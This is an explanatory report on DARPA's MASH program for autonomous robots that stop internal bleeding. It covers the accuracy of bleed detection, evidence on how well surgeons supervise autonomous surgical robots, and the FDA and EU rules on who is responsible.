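| Stop the bleeding | Instrument works when a person positions it | Bleeding stopped within 1 hour of starting the search, and no more than 30% of blood lost by 48 hours after injury |

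The position target allows the system to place the bleed up to a centimeter upstream of its true site, toward the heart, but never downstream, because blood would keep pouring out if the robot plugged the artery downstream of the hole. Plugging it upstream stops the flow, though it also cuts off blood to some healthy tissue.

DARPA asks the teams to plan for multiple bleeds, where a 90 percent success rate at locating each one is less impressive. If the errors are independent, the robot will find both of two bleeds 81 percent of the time and all of three bleeds 73 percent of the time.

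The target for blood loss is demanding. Willis wants test animals that lose about 20 percent of their blood in the first hour, with about half of them surviving, presumably without treatment. In a person with five liters of blood, that is one liter, or 0.28 milliliters per second. If the search starts at the moment of injury and the robot takes the full hour, the target allows only another half liter over the next 47 hours, or 0.003 milliliters per second. The robot would have to reduce the bleeding by about 99 percent and keep it at that level for nearly two days.

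A soldier will already have been bleeding for some time when a search starts. At the test rate, if the bleeding stayed constant, the soldier would pass the 30 percent limit after 90 minutes and lose two liters in two hours. Many wounded soldiers in Ukraine wait longer than that to reach any medical post. A soldier who arrived after eight hours and needed the full hour of treatment would stay within the limit only if the bleeding were no faster than 0.046 milliliters per second, a sixth of the test rate.

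### Why the accuracy depends on who is scanned

DARPA's targets for detecting bleeding are predictive values. The positive predictive value is the share of people with a positive result who are bleeding, and the negative predictive value is the share of people with a negative result who are not. Both values depend on how many of the people scanned are bleeding, as well as on the device.

The properties that belong more to the device itself are its sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of bleeding people it flags, and specificity is the share of people without a bleed whom it clears. If *p* is the proportion of people scanned who are bleeding, then:

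positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

If half of the people scanned are bleeding, a scanner with 95 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity has a positive predictive value of 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.025), or 95 percent. If only a tenth are bleeding, the value falls to 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045), or 68 percent. The next table shows the results this scanner would give for 1,000 casualties.

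| Share bleeding | Bleeding and flagged | Flagged by mistake | Positive predictive value | Bleeding but cleared | Correctly cleared | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 855 | 5 | 99% | 45 | 95 | 68% |
| 50% | 475 | 25 | 95% | 25 | 475 | 95% |
| 10% | 95 | 45 | 68% | 5 | 855 | 99% |
| 2% | 19 | 49 | 28% | 1 | 931 | 99.9% |

Which row applies would depend on the medics. Willis reports that in the wars after 2001, more than 10 percent of the people the US military evacuated for suspected torso bleeding turned out not to have it. That suggests that up to 90 percent of the people scanned would be bleeding, as in the top row. False alarms would then be rare, but 45 of the 140 people the scanner cleared would be bleeding. This is a serious problem because Willis also hopes the scanner will let commanders send soldiers without internal bleeding back to duty.

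But someone had already examined those evacuees and thought they were bleeding. A medic with a quick, painless scanner would probably use it on many more people, including anyone near an explosion. A smaller share of them would be bleeding, and false alarms would become common. In the US trauma registry that Stannard and colleagues studied, about 2 percent of battle injuries met their definition of non-compressible torso hemorrhage, which is close to the share in the bottom row.

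A surgeon using an ordinary scanner checks the result before she operates, so a false alarm wastes some of her time. In MASH the software decides whether to treat, so a false alarm could put instruments into the abdomen of a patient who didn't need them and keep the robot busy for up to an hour while someone else bled. The system might catch the mistake by looking inside with a camera, since Willis allows it to return to an earlier step at any point.

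The final tests will include some animals without a bleed, but the published targets don't fix how many. A scanner that reached a positive predictive value of 95 percent when half the animals were bleeding would miss that target if only a tenth were. To reach it with a tenth bleeding, at the same sensitivity, the scanner would need a specificity of 99.4 percent. Targets for sensitivity and specificity would be more informative, and DARPA could then use them to calculate the predictive values for the casualties medics expect to scan.

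The number of animals also limits what the tests can show. A team would need 59 correct positive results in a row to rule out an error rate above 5 percent, and the government plans to use a limited number of large animals. To judge whether a system meets its targets, the government will combine its own results with those of the team that built the system, whose tests may include simulations and phantoms.

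### What MASH leaves out

Willis has kept the program narrow, which is reasonable for three years and $32.4 million, but it means that a team could meet every target and still be far from treating a soldier. He excludes the following:

- Tests on people. All the surgical tests use animals or substitutes for them.
- A portable device. The teams build a laboratory system that can survive two trips to the test site. In month 36, they present a design for a portable version, which DARPA won't pay anyone to manufacture.
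- People who would die of bleeding within 30 minutes. DARPA assumes that the system couldn't begin treating them soon enough.
- Bleeding in the chest. The program covers only the abdomen and pelvis.
- Holes in the bowel, and the contamination they cause. The soldier would still need a surgeon to deal with these within about two days.
- New robots, surgical tools and sensors. Each team must use a robot that already has, or is seeking, approval for some kind of surgery. A da Vinci would qualify, but Willis will favor lighter machines that need less power.

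The targets also don't include survival, so a robot could meet them even if the animal later died of shock or infection. Government researchers will separately study how much blood, medication and intensive care the animals need to live for 48 hours. Those results could matter as much as the robot's performance, because a post that runs out of blood can't use a robot that depends on a steady supply of it. Willis set the 30 percent limit on blood loss partly because he expects such shortages.

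The part of the system that finds bleeding could be useful well before the rest. Willis's briefing treats "find the bleed" and "stop the bleed" as separate products with separate routes to regulatory approval. He suggests paramedics and remote emergency rooms could use the technology, not just armies. A rural doctor who knew a patient was bleeding from the spleen could call for a helicopter at once. A mistake by the scanner would also be less dangerous because a person would still decide what to do.

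### The Surgical Competition

In September 2026, DARPA announced a contest for trauma robots with $3.5 million in prizes. Teams from any country could apply until October 30, according to the rules in DARPA's *Surgical*. Teams that qualify attend a workshop in January 2027, and the scored competition runs from March 20 to 26.

The contest tests whether a robot can work alongside a surgeon on a complex procedure, perform critical surgical tasks by itself, and learn a new task from a few examples. The last skill bears directly on the shortage of training data in MASH.

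Unlike MASH, which excludes the surgeon from the start, the competition seeks robots that first assist surgeons and "eventually" perform complex procedures independently. DARPA says the goal is to assist human surgeons, and also that this will provide "infinite" surgical capacity on demand.

These two aims conflict. If a surgeon's time is the bottleneck and a robot takes over half of her work on each patient, she can treat twice as many patients. If it takes over 90 percent, she can treat ten times as many. The number becomes infinite only when the robot does all the work, at which point it replaces the surgeon instead of assisting her. Even then, the post would run out of blood, beds and medics. An assistant that doubled a surgeon's output would still be a great help after a mass casualty event, and it would be much easier to build than a robot that needed no surgeon.

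DARPA is also looking for machines that could help before surgery. *DARPA launches search for robot medics to treat battlefield casualties* (Peck, 2026) describes a plan for small robots that link together to drag the wounded to safety, inject drugs and form splints around broken limbs. In the DARPA Triage Challenge, teams use sensors on autonomous vehicles to find casualties and judge how badly they are hurt. Half of the score in the final event, held in November 2026, was for doing this quickly and accurately, according to DARPA's *systems competition*.

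### Two descriptions of the human role

DARPA describes the people in MASH differently to engineers and to the public. The medic in MASH doesn't make the medical decisions, but a reader of DARPA's news release, *Sensor-guided robots could boost lifesaving combat casualty care* (2025), could easily conclude that the medic remains in charge. The release says the robots would find and stop bleeding "with only limited direct human assistance." But it also describes software that gives medics "precise, real-time guidance," and Willis compares the technology to GPS, whose directions a driver can ignore.

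The solicitation requires Level 5 autonomy and assigns the choice of treatment to the software. It also gives the medic "limited oversight and support," without explaining what oversight means for someone who may not decide whether to treat. A medic who sees the robot moving toward the wrong organ ought to be able to stop it, but he may not recognize the error, and stopping could leave the patient bleeding. At a design review in month 21, the teams have to describe how the medic and the system will interact, so this part of the human role is still largely up to them.

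The release also compares MASH with the defibrillators on airport walls. This comparison is better than the one with GPS in one respect, because a defibrillator makes a medical decision. It reads the heart's rhythm and determines whether a shock is appropriate, so an untrained bystander can use it. But that is a single yes-or-no decision, and the shock goes through pads on the skin. Even with a simple screen for the medic, a MASH system would have to choose among many vessels, organs and treatments, then carry out its choice inside the body for up to an hour.

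In a separate call for technology that detects hidden bleeding, DARPA leaves treatment decisions to a medic instead of a fully autonomous device. It asks for a display that shows where the blood is coming from and how fast, so that the medic can decide whom to treat and evacuate first. The device would have to solve much the same sensing problem as MASH, but its readings, including any wrong ones, would go to the medic before anything entered the patient's body.

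## What a supervising surgeon does, and how well supervision works

A MASH robot would have only a medic beside it. The few robots that already cut tissue by themselves in hospitals do so under a surgeon's supervision. The surgeon decides whether to operate, approves the plan and watches the robot. If something goes wrong, she must notice it, stop the robot, take over and finish by hand. The evidence that surgeons can do these tasks is much stronger for some than for others.

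### Cutting the prostate with a water jet

The AquaBeam, made by PROCEPT BioRobotics, treats men whose enlarged prostate blocks the flow of urine. It cuts away tissue with a fast, thin jet of salt water. Innolitics' *AQUABEAM System* reproduces the 2017 summary in which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained why it allowed the machine onto the market.

The urologist decides whether the patient should have the operation, with no input from the robot. She has to rule out prostate cancer and infection and check that the patient can stop taking blood thinners. She then inserts the cutting instrument through the urethra and an ultrasound probe through the rectum, finds the landmarks on the live picture, and sets the angle, width and depth of the cut. According to PROCEPT BioRobotics (2022), she draws the boundary to spare the bladder neck, the muscle that holds back urine and the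 ducts that carry semen.

Software can do part of the planning in HYDROS, a newer model. The FDA's October 2025 clearance describes an optional feature that outlines the prostate and places four landmarks. The urologist can move the landmarks, then authorizes the treatment on a touchscreen or with a button.

With the AquaBeam, the surgeon presses a foot pedal to start the jet, then watches on ultrasound as the machine follows her plan. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Fluid jet system for prostate tissue removal* requires that physicians learn how to override the machine or stop the cutting. In the trial on which the FDA based its decision, the jet cut for an average of 3.9 minutes in a 33-minute procedure, while surgeons using the standard method cut for 27 minutes.

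*Aquablation/AquaBeam Waterjet Therapy for Benign Prostatic Hyperplasia* describes what surgeons in Italy do after the robot's waterjet stops. They decide whether to make another pass, then remove the loose tissue with a wire loop and seal the bleeding vessels with electric current or a laser. They finish by hand in every case, whether or not the robot has failed. The HYDROS documents specify a urologist who knows the ordinary operation and can manage its complications, so the supervisor could have operated without the robot.

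The trial randomly assigned 181 men to the robot or the standard operation. Symptoms improved about equally in both groups. Within three months, 25 percent of the robot group and 40 percent of the standard group had a complication that the trial counted. The difference was mainly because fewer men in the robot group lost normal ejaculation. Supervised autonomy can therefore work well in patients, at least when the surgeon makes the plan minutes before the cut and has to watch closely for only about four minutes. The trial can't show how much of the safety came from supervision, because surgeons supervised every robotic operation.

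### Abandoning the robot

Studies of the bone-milling robot ROBODOC give a better idea of how often a supervisor has to step in. *Complications and downsides of the robotic total knee arthroplasty* (Nogalo, Meena and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 21 studies. In one, surgeons abandoned the robot in 22 of 100 planned operations: two during planning, five after the patient was under anesthesia, five after exposing the bone and ten after milling had begun. The rate was lower in Frankfurt, where surgeons switched to manual technique in five of the first 100 knee operations with ROBODOC, according to *A Perspective on Robotic Assistance for Knee Arthroplasty*.

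A surgeon who stops using ROBODOC partway through can finish with ordinary tools, and the operation can pause while she gets them. Some of the failures were also easy to notice. In two other studies in the review, a motor failed and a marker that the robot used to locate the bone was defective.

But supervisors didn't prevent every injury. *Evidence for robots* cites a study of hip replacements in which ROBODOC had technical complications in 9.3 percent of operations. Some of these were stoppages, but the robot also damaged the hip socket and milled a defect into the top of the thighbone, even though a surgeon was presumably watching and able to stop it.

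Nogalo and colleagues found reports of abandoned operations only for robots that cut by themselves, not for robots like the MAKO, where the surgeon moves the cutter. This may be partly because most of the robots that cut by themselves were older designs. More recent robots can fail too. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* covers 521 problem reports that the FDA received between 2017 and 2021. Surgeons switched to manual technique in 71 of them, and 146 involved a delay, which averaged 18 minutes. These figures don't give a failure rate, because operations that go well aren't reported.

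Some machines do work that the surgeon can't finish by hand. Yip and Das describe how a surgeon using the CyberKnife marks the tumor on a scan, adjusts the plan that the software proposes and oversees the treatment. If the machine fails, she can stop the radiation, but nobody can aim the beams by hand. That is usually acceptable because the treatment can wait for another day.

### Approving a plan that looks right

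An error in a plan that looks right is much harder for a surgeon to notice than a stopped motor. Researchers have rarely tested how often surgeons catch such errors when a robot operates by itself, so most of the evidence comes from related tasks.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the clearest experiment, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of mammograms rated correctly from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones.

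A urologist checking landmarks that HYDROS has placed does something similar, but she can see the prostate's outline herself, and her software is probably wrong much less often than 12 times in 40. Fewer errors would harm fewer patients, but could also make her less likely to look for errors.

One study did involve surgeons, although they were judging text. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* reports that cardiac surgeons rated five AI language models' answers to 15 difficult cases and could change their ratings after seeing experts' answers. They withdrew approval in 7.6 percent of ratings and added it in 2.6 percent, so their first judgments had been too generous more often than too harsh.

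*Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study in which clinicians changed a correct decision to follow a computer's wrong advice in 6 percent of cases. This figure isn't comparable with the apparently much worse mammogram result, because it seems to be a percentage of all cases, including those in which the advice was right.

### Watching for a long time

People are bad at watching a robot that seldom fails. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026), a paper on education, cites later laboratory experiments with automated aids that were very reliable but not perfect. People using the aids did worse than people without them. They missed 55 percent of the events when the aid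 failed to alert them, and followed almost all of its wrong instructions.

None of these volunteers was a surgeon responsible for a patient, and a surgeon has stronger reasons to stay alert. But the length of the task probably still matters. The water jet cuts for four minutes, whereas STAR took an hour on average to sew a live pig's bowel, and MASH allows its robot up to an hour to stop the bleeding.

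People can also miss things while concentrating hard. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people counted how often a surgeon used an instrument, and many couldn't remember afterward how many swabs remained in the wound. It notes that most such studies don't establish why people missed something. The review also suggests that hiring more capable people may not help, because standard tests of mental ability hardly predict who will notice something truly unexpected.

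A console can make this worse by narrowing what the surgeon sees. Surgeons may become so absorbed in the picture that they lose track of the rest of the room, according to *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery*, and a bedside team with less to do may stop paying attention. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* adds that the surgeon may be slow to recognize warnings from the anesthesia team. In both papers, the surgeon is only a few meters from the patient. A surgeon in another city would depend even more on the camera and on what people in the operating room chose to tell her.

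A surgeon who distrusts the robot may still rely on it more than one would expect. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), a study of robots outside surgery, people rated how much they trusted a robot and how much they relied on it. On the line that best fits their answers, a trust rating of 3 corresponds to a reliance rating of about 5, on a scale from 0 to 10. These ratings were self-reported, so they may not match how much people actually relied on the robot.

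### What a slow takeover costs in blood

Suppose a robot tears a vessel that bleeds at 5 milliliters per second, and the surgeon needs 30 seconds to notice, stop the robot, take control and clamp the vessel. The patient loses 30 × 5 = 150 milliliters of blood, or 3 percent of an adult's five liters, which a healthy patient would tolerate easily.

Thirty seconds is plausible if the surgeon is already at a console and the instruments still work. If she has to open the abdomen, it takes much longer. Ballas, Cesta and colleagues (2019), in *Emergency Undocking Curriculum in Robotic Surgery*, timed 21 gynecologists and trainees operating on an artificial torso with a da Vinci robot when a vessel began to bleed. They needed an average of 139 seconds to get the robot out of the way and start opening the abdomen. Four weeks later, after instruction and practice, they needed an average of 89 seconds.

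| Time until takeover | Blood lost at 5 mL per second | Share of five liters |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 150 mL | 3% |
| 89 seconds (after training) | 445 mL | 9% |
| 139 seconds (before training) | 695 mL | 14% |
| 400 seconds | 2,000 mL | 40%, the lethal amount in Willis's briefing |

The measured times end when the surgeon begins to open the abdomen, so the bleeding would continue after that. A wounded soldier also starts with less blood. If he had already lost 1.5 liters, his total loss would reach two liters after 100 seconds, which is between the trained and untrained times.

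Hübler, Hensel and colleagues (2026), in *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery*, used a mannequin to simulate a different emergency, a patient's heart stopping during robotic surgery. Staff removed a da Vinci from the mannequin in 21 seconds and a Hugo, a competing robot, in 41 seconds. The same staff had taken four to six minutes to remove the robots from real patients in routine operations. Some of the difference comes from using a mannequin, and some from staff hurrying in the simulated emergency.

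Each of these teams had six members: two surgeons, an anesthesiologist and three nurses. Responding to massive bleeding can involve many more people. *Development and Clinical Deployment of the Systematic Urgent Team Response* describes one hospital's rehearsal for it, which had 29 participants, among them chest and vascular surgeons, pharmacists and blood bank staff. A Role 1 post might have two or three people and no surgeon.

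The surgeon also needs to know what is happening when she takes over from the robot. In the driving study *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, 15 licensed drivers used a da Vinci console to take over a simulated self-driving car. The researchers assessed the drivers' awareness partly by freezing the simulation and questioning them. Researchers could similarly pause a simulated operation just after a takeover and ask the surgeon which vessels the robot had already clipped.

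### One surgeon and five robots

Supervised autonomy would ease the shortage of surgeons most if one surgeon could oversee several robots. If she oversees five and each needs her 10 percent of the time, together they need half her time on average, which seems manageable.

If a surgeon supervises five robots that each need help 10 percent of the time, independently of one another, the chance that none needs help at a given moment is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. The chance that exactly one does is 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or 33 percent. The other 8 percent of the time, almost five minutes in every hour, two or more need help at once.

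The risk is higher for a patient whose robot needs help, because the chance that at least one of the other four robots also needs it is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 percent.

| Robots per surgeon | Share of time that two or more need help | Chance that another robot needs help when yours does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | 3% | 19% |
| 5 | 8% | 34% |
| 10 | 26% | 61% |

In planned surgery, a robot could often hold still until the supervising surgeon was free. But a patient bleeding at 5 milliliters per second would lose 600 milliliters during a two-minute wait.

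The real figures would probably be higher. Robots running the same software may fail on the same kind of wound, a jammed link could interrupt all five operations at once, and the worst injuries arrive together after an attack. The surgeon would also need time to understand each new case before she could help. The 10 percent assumption is optimistic, since STAR needed correction on about one stitch in three in live pigs. If each robot needed help 30 percent of the time, two or more of the five would need it at once 47 percent of the time.

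### Robots that ask for help

A surgeon would not have to watch a robot constantly if it could tell when it was about to fail. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (Thompson, Koe and colleagues, 2025) describes such a robot, built with a research version of the da Vinci to pull pieces of chicken and beef into a chosen shape.

The software consists of five neural networks that the team trained on the same simulated examples, each from a different random start. Each network proposes a movement, and the robot uses the average. If the tissue resembles the training examples, the proposals should be similar and become more so as the robot works. The change in disagreement after the first movement predicted failure well, though the amount of disagreement predicted it poorly. When the disagreement didn't shrink fast enough, the robot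 stopped and a person finished the task by teleoperation.

Over 40 trials, the success rate rose from 47.5 percent without this method to 95 percent with it. The 95 percent includes the tasks that a person finished. When the software used only the disagreement about position, the results were as follows:

| | Robot asked for help | Robot continued alone |
|---|---|---|
| It would have failed alone | 19 | 2 |
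| It would have succeeded alone | 4 | 15 |

The robot detected 19 of its 21 failures, which is impressive for such a simple method. But it handed the task to a person in 23 of 40 trials, and it failed in two of the 17 it continued alone. The team deliberately included difficult cases, and a better robot would need less help. With this one, a surgeon supervising two robots would have both waiting for her in about a third of cases.

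Thompson and colleagues recognize that needless requests can also do harm, by taking the supervisor away from another patient. They want to minimize

missed failures + (chance that a needless request causes a failure elsewhere) × (needless requests).

If a surgeon supervises one robot, that chance is close to zero, so the robot should ask the surgeon for help whenever it is uncertain. With five robots the chance is higher, so each should ask less often and will miss more of its own failures. Adding robots therefore makes each one less safe, even if the software stays the same.

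Five networks with the same training can make the same mistake, so the robot can still be confident when it is wrong. A separate program that monitors the movements might catch some of these errors. *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2020) describes a program that checks two research robots for unsafe movements. It scored 0.88 for moving blocks and 0.76 for sewing, where 1 is perfect and both missed errors and false alarms lower the score. Neither method would detect that the robot was treating the wrong organ if its movements were otherwise safe.

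### Approval at fixed points

Another remedy is to have the robot stop before each dangerous step until the surgeon approves it. HYDROS requires the surgeon's authorization, and in the experiments on live pigs an operator approved each firing of STAR's needle. The surgeon can then concentrate on those steps instead of having to stay alert for an hour.

Approval takes time, however. If a surgeon spends ten seconds approving each of the 17 tasks in SRT-H's procedure, that adds 170 seconds, which hardly matters in a planned gallbladder removal. But a patient bleeding at 5 milliliters per second would lose 850 milliliters of blood in that time. To stop a bleed, a robot would need approval for a whole sequence of steps at once, perhaps with a limit on where and for how long it may work.

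Approval is also only as good as the surgeon's check, and the mammogram experiment shows how poor such a check can be. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* suggests showing users how uncertain the software is, stressing that they are accountable, and training them to know when it is unreliable. The surgeon could also mark her own boundary before seeing the software's, but this would lose much of the time the software saves. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* concludes that such measures can reduce overreliance but can't reliably remove it. It also says that heavy workload, complex tasks and time pressure make overreliance more likely, and an operation on a bleeding soldier involves all three.

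### Practice in taking over

The evidence that practice helps is stronger. Teams studied by Hübler and colleagues needed 58 seconds to start chest compressions in their first simulation and 32 seconds in an unannounced one three to five months later. *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* cites a study in which 20 simulations cut the time needed to switch from robotic to open surgery by 55 percent. Many of the errors had come from doing steps in the wrong order, which a team can fix by agreeing on the order.

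These were simulations, and the participants in Ballas and colleagues' study knew that the researchers wanted them to be fast. But drills cost little, and the gains were similar in several hospitals. The participants did not practice noticing a problem, because they were given an obvious emergency, such as a sudden pool of red fluid.

Supervisors also need to keep up the skills they would use after a takeover. *The digital scalpel* warns that surgeons may lose these skills, as pilots who relied heavily on autopilots did. There is little direct evidence of this in surgery. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* cites an education study in which students who had practiced with AI scored 17 percent lower on an exam without it than students who had never used it. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* proposes testing trainee surgeons in a similar way, by removing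 the AI guidance and seeing whether they can still operate.

The problem would grow over a generation, because today's supervisors learned to operate before the robots were in use. If robots do most of the routine cases, later supervisors will have done fewer operations by hand, and the operations left to them will be the ones the robots couldn't finish.

### When supervision exists only on paper

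The case for supervision is that supervisors have finished knee replacements that ROBODOC couldn't, corrected STAR's missed stitches and doubled the success rate of Thompson and colleagues' robot. *On Healthcare Robots* (2021) argues that more autonomy for the robot needn't mean less human oversight, because staff still prepare the patient, choose the robot's task and keep the patient stable. Patients also seem to want human oversight. Everyone interviewed for *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* expected the surgeon to be physically present, even if the robot operated.

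The case against relying on supervision is that a surgeon can be present, approve every step and still add very little. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* warns that repeated acceptance can turn active reasoning into "passive confirmation." Surgeons may also be under pressure not to object. *The ethical landscape of robot-assisted surgery* (2024) raises the possibility that they will have to justify departing from the machine's suggestion but not following it. The hospital could then say that a human was in charge, and the surgeon might be liable for errors she had no realistic chance of catching.

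Both sides are right, but about different kinds of error. Supervising surgeons do well when the failure is obvious, the patient can wait and the surgeons could do the operation themselves, as in most of the successes above. They do badly when an error looks plausible, and nobody can do well without time to act. A remote surgeon with five bleeding patients, a narrow camera view and no colleague at the bedside would be able to supervise very little.

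A hospital or army could test its supervising surgeons in a simulator before relying on them. It could mix a few wrong plans and badly placed clips with many correct ones, without telling the surgeons which cases contained errors. The share of errors they caught and how quickly they acted would be better evidence of the arrangement's safety than a surgeon's approval of every step.

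## Which rules apply and who is responsible

The law on surgery assumes that a surgeon is in the operating room and makes the decisions. In the United States, the FDA decides which machines companies may sell, the states decide who may practice medicine, and the courts decide who pays when a patient is injured. None has firm rules for a surgeon in another city or for a robot that chooses what to cut.

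### What the FDA has allowed

In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) found 49 robots in FDA records from 2015 to 2023. Their autonomy scale has no Level 0, so robots like the da Vinci count as Level 1.

| Level | Robots | Robots with clinical test data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 13 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | 0 | 0 |

One of the three Level 3 robots is the TSolution One, the successor to ROBODOC. Another takes samples from the prostate, and the third harvests hair follicles. None of them dissects or sews soft tissue.

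*Surgery 4.0* puts bone milling and laser eye surgery at Level 4, because the machine removes tissue by itself once the surgeon has set it up. But a laser following a fixed program makes no decisions during the operation, so Level 2 or 3 seems a better fit. Lee and colleagues would have missed the lasers that reshape the cornea, because they looked only at moderate-risk devices and the FDA treats these lasers as high-risk.

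The total has since passed 50, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*. There seems to be no newer count by level, but the new autonomous features have been modest. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), a presentation by an FDA official, gives the example of Maestro, which moves the camera by itself to keep an instrument centered in the picture. HYDROS, which the FDA first cleared in 2024, proposes landmarks for the urologist to check.

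### The routes through the FDA

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk and has put surgical robots in the middle one, Class II. A company has several ways to get a robot to patients:

| Route | What the company has to show | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | The robot is substantially equivalent to one already on the market | 44 of the 49 robots |
| De Novo | Nothing equivalent exists, but special rules can control the risk | The other five, including the AquaBeam |
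| Premarket approval | A high-risk (Class III) device is safe and effective | Possibly Levels 4 and 5 |
| Humanitarian exemption | Probable benefit outweighs the risk, for a condition affecting at most 8,000 Americans a year | Rare conditions |
| Investigational exemption | The risks to participants are justified | Trials, including telesurgery |
| Emergency use authorization | The device may be effective, and no adequate alternative is available | Declared emergencies, including military ones |

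Under the 510(k) route, a company compares its robot with an earlier one, whose maker compared it with one before that, so small changes can add up to a very different machine. Lee and colleagues call this weakness "predicate creep" and want clinical evidence before more autonomous robots reach patients. Agler warns that adding autonomy to a Class II device may mean it needs premarket approval. One risk she lists is that a machine may carry out an error before anyone can interrupt it.

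The FDA's new draft guidance on surgical robots excludes remotely operated and autonomous systems, though some of its advice may apply to them, according to an insurer's summary, Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026). A console counts as remote if it is outside the patient's operating room, even if it is next door. Kelly (2026), in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, describes the September draft as a 50-page document covering delay, instrument control, cybersecurity and training.

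The FDA held a workshop on the excluded systems on December 2 and 3. Its *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026) describes the goal as deepening the agency's own understanding, so firm rules are probably some way off. Industry and patient groups want the FDA to limit the draft's cybersecurity requirements, according to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*. The attacks on the Raven are a reason to be cautious about limiting those requirements, at least for robots on a shared network.

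For now, American telesurgery depends on investigational exemptions. A study with serious risks needs approval from both the FDA and an ethics board, and the exemption doesn't allow the company to sell the robot for that use. On October 25, 2026, Patel used an exemption to operate on a man with prostate cancer 35 miles away in Florida, while another surgeon, Marcio Moschovas, was with the patient. EconoTimes' *Florida Surgeon Performs Robotic Prostatectomy From 35 Miles Away* (2026) reports that the hospital group knew of no earlier robotic telesurgery between two American sites. Intuitive demonstrated telesurgery software in 2025, but MedTech Dive reported that it had neither US clearance nor the CE mark required for sale in Europe.

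### Emergency authorization for the military

DARPA has left regulatory approval of a complete MASH system until after the program. An army that wanted to use such a robot sooner could ask for emergency authorization. Hunnicutt (2026), in *The Intersection of FDA Regulations and DoW Operations*, lists the laws involved, of which the most important here is Public Law 115-92, from 2017. Under that law:

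1. The defense secretary determines that US forces face a heightened risk of attack with something that could kill them.
2. The health secretary declares that the situation justifies emergency use.
3. The FDA authorizes the product if it is reasonable to believe that it may work, if its likely benefits outweigh its risks, and if there is no adequate approved alternative.

The law ended a dispute over authority between the FDA and the Defense Department, according to Citeline's *FDA Authorizes Emergency Use Of Devices In War Time*. The FDA kept the power to make the final decision.

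A close precedent is the FDA's July 2018 authorization of French freeze-dried plasma for American troops bleeding from gunshot or blast wounds when ordinary plasma was unavailable or impractical. Conventional weapons can therefore justify an authorization, as can chemical or biological ones. But the French military had already used the plasma for years, whereas a MASH robot would finish its program without having been tested on people. The lack of any surgeon at Role 1 would strengthen the case for authorizing the robot.

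Soldiers can normally refuse a product authorized this way. The president can waive that right in writing on national security grounds.

### Trials on people who cannot consent

Most patients bleeding to death can't weigh the risks of joining a trial. The FDA allows researchers to enroll people without consent if their lives are in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and treatment has to start before a relative can decide for them. Animal and other studies must indicate that the treatment could directly benefit the people enrolled. The researchers must also consult the community beforehand, publish their plans and results, and have an independent committee monitor the data.

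These conditions make a trauma robot hard to test safely. A trial would be safest in a city hospital with surgeons standing by, but it would be hard to call the existing treatment there unsatisfactory. In a place without a surgeon, the existing treatment would easily count as unsatisfactory, but nobody could rescue the patient if the robot failed. A reasonable first step would be to test only the part that finds the bleeding, in a hospital where a surgeon operates as usual.

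Emergency trials matter because promising treatments can turn out to be harmful. In 2023, Jan Jansen and colleagues reported a British trial in which doctors put a balloon in the aorta of severely bleeding patients, as a MASH robot might do. After 90 days, 54 percent of those assigned to the balloon had died, compared with 42 percent of those assigned to standard care alone. The trial had only 90 patients, so the true difference is uncertain, but it provided no evidence that the balloon reduced deaths.

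Federal law also generally bars the US Defense Department from funding experiments on people without advance consent from the participant or, if the research is meant to benefit the participant, from a legal representative. The defense secretary can waive this requirement for a product that the armed forces need and that may directly help the participant. In the European Union, researchers can seek consent afterward only if the study adds minimal risk compared with standard treatment. A first trial of an autonomous trauma robot could hardly meet that condition.

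### Human oversight in Europe

The EU's AI Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment before sale, as surgical robots do. The manufacturer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, override it, and stop it in a safe state. The hospital must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

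The EU AI Act doesn't require a surgeon in the room, and the oversight it does require depends on the risk and the robot's autonomy. A stop button alone might not be enough, because stopping mid-operation isn't always safe, and a medic who can't judge the robot's work probably couldn't oversee it adequately. These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028.

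The Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military purposes. It would apply to the same robot in a civilian hospital, so a manufacturer hoping to sell to both armed forces and civilian hospitals would still have to design for oversight.

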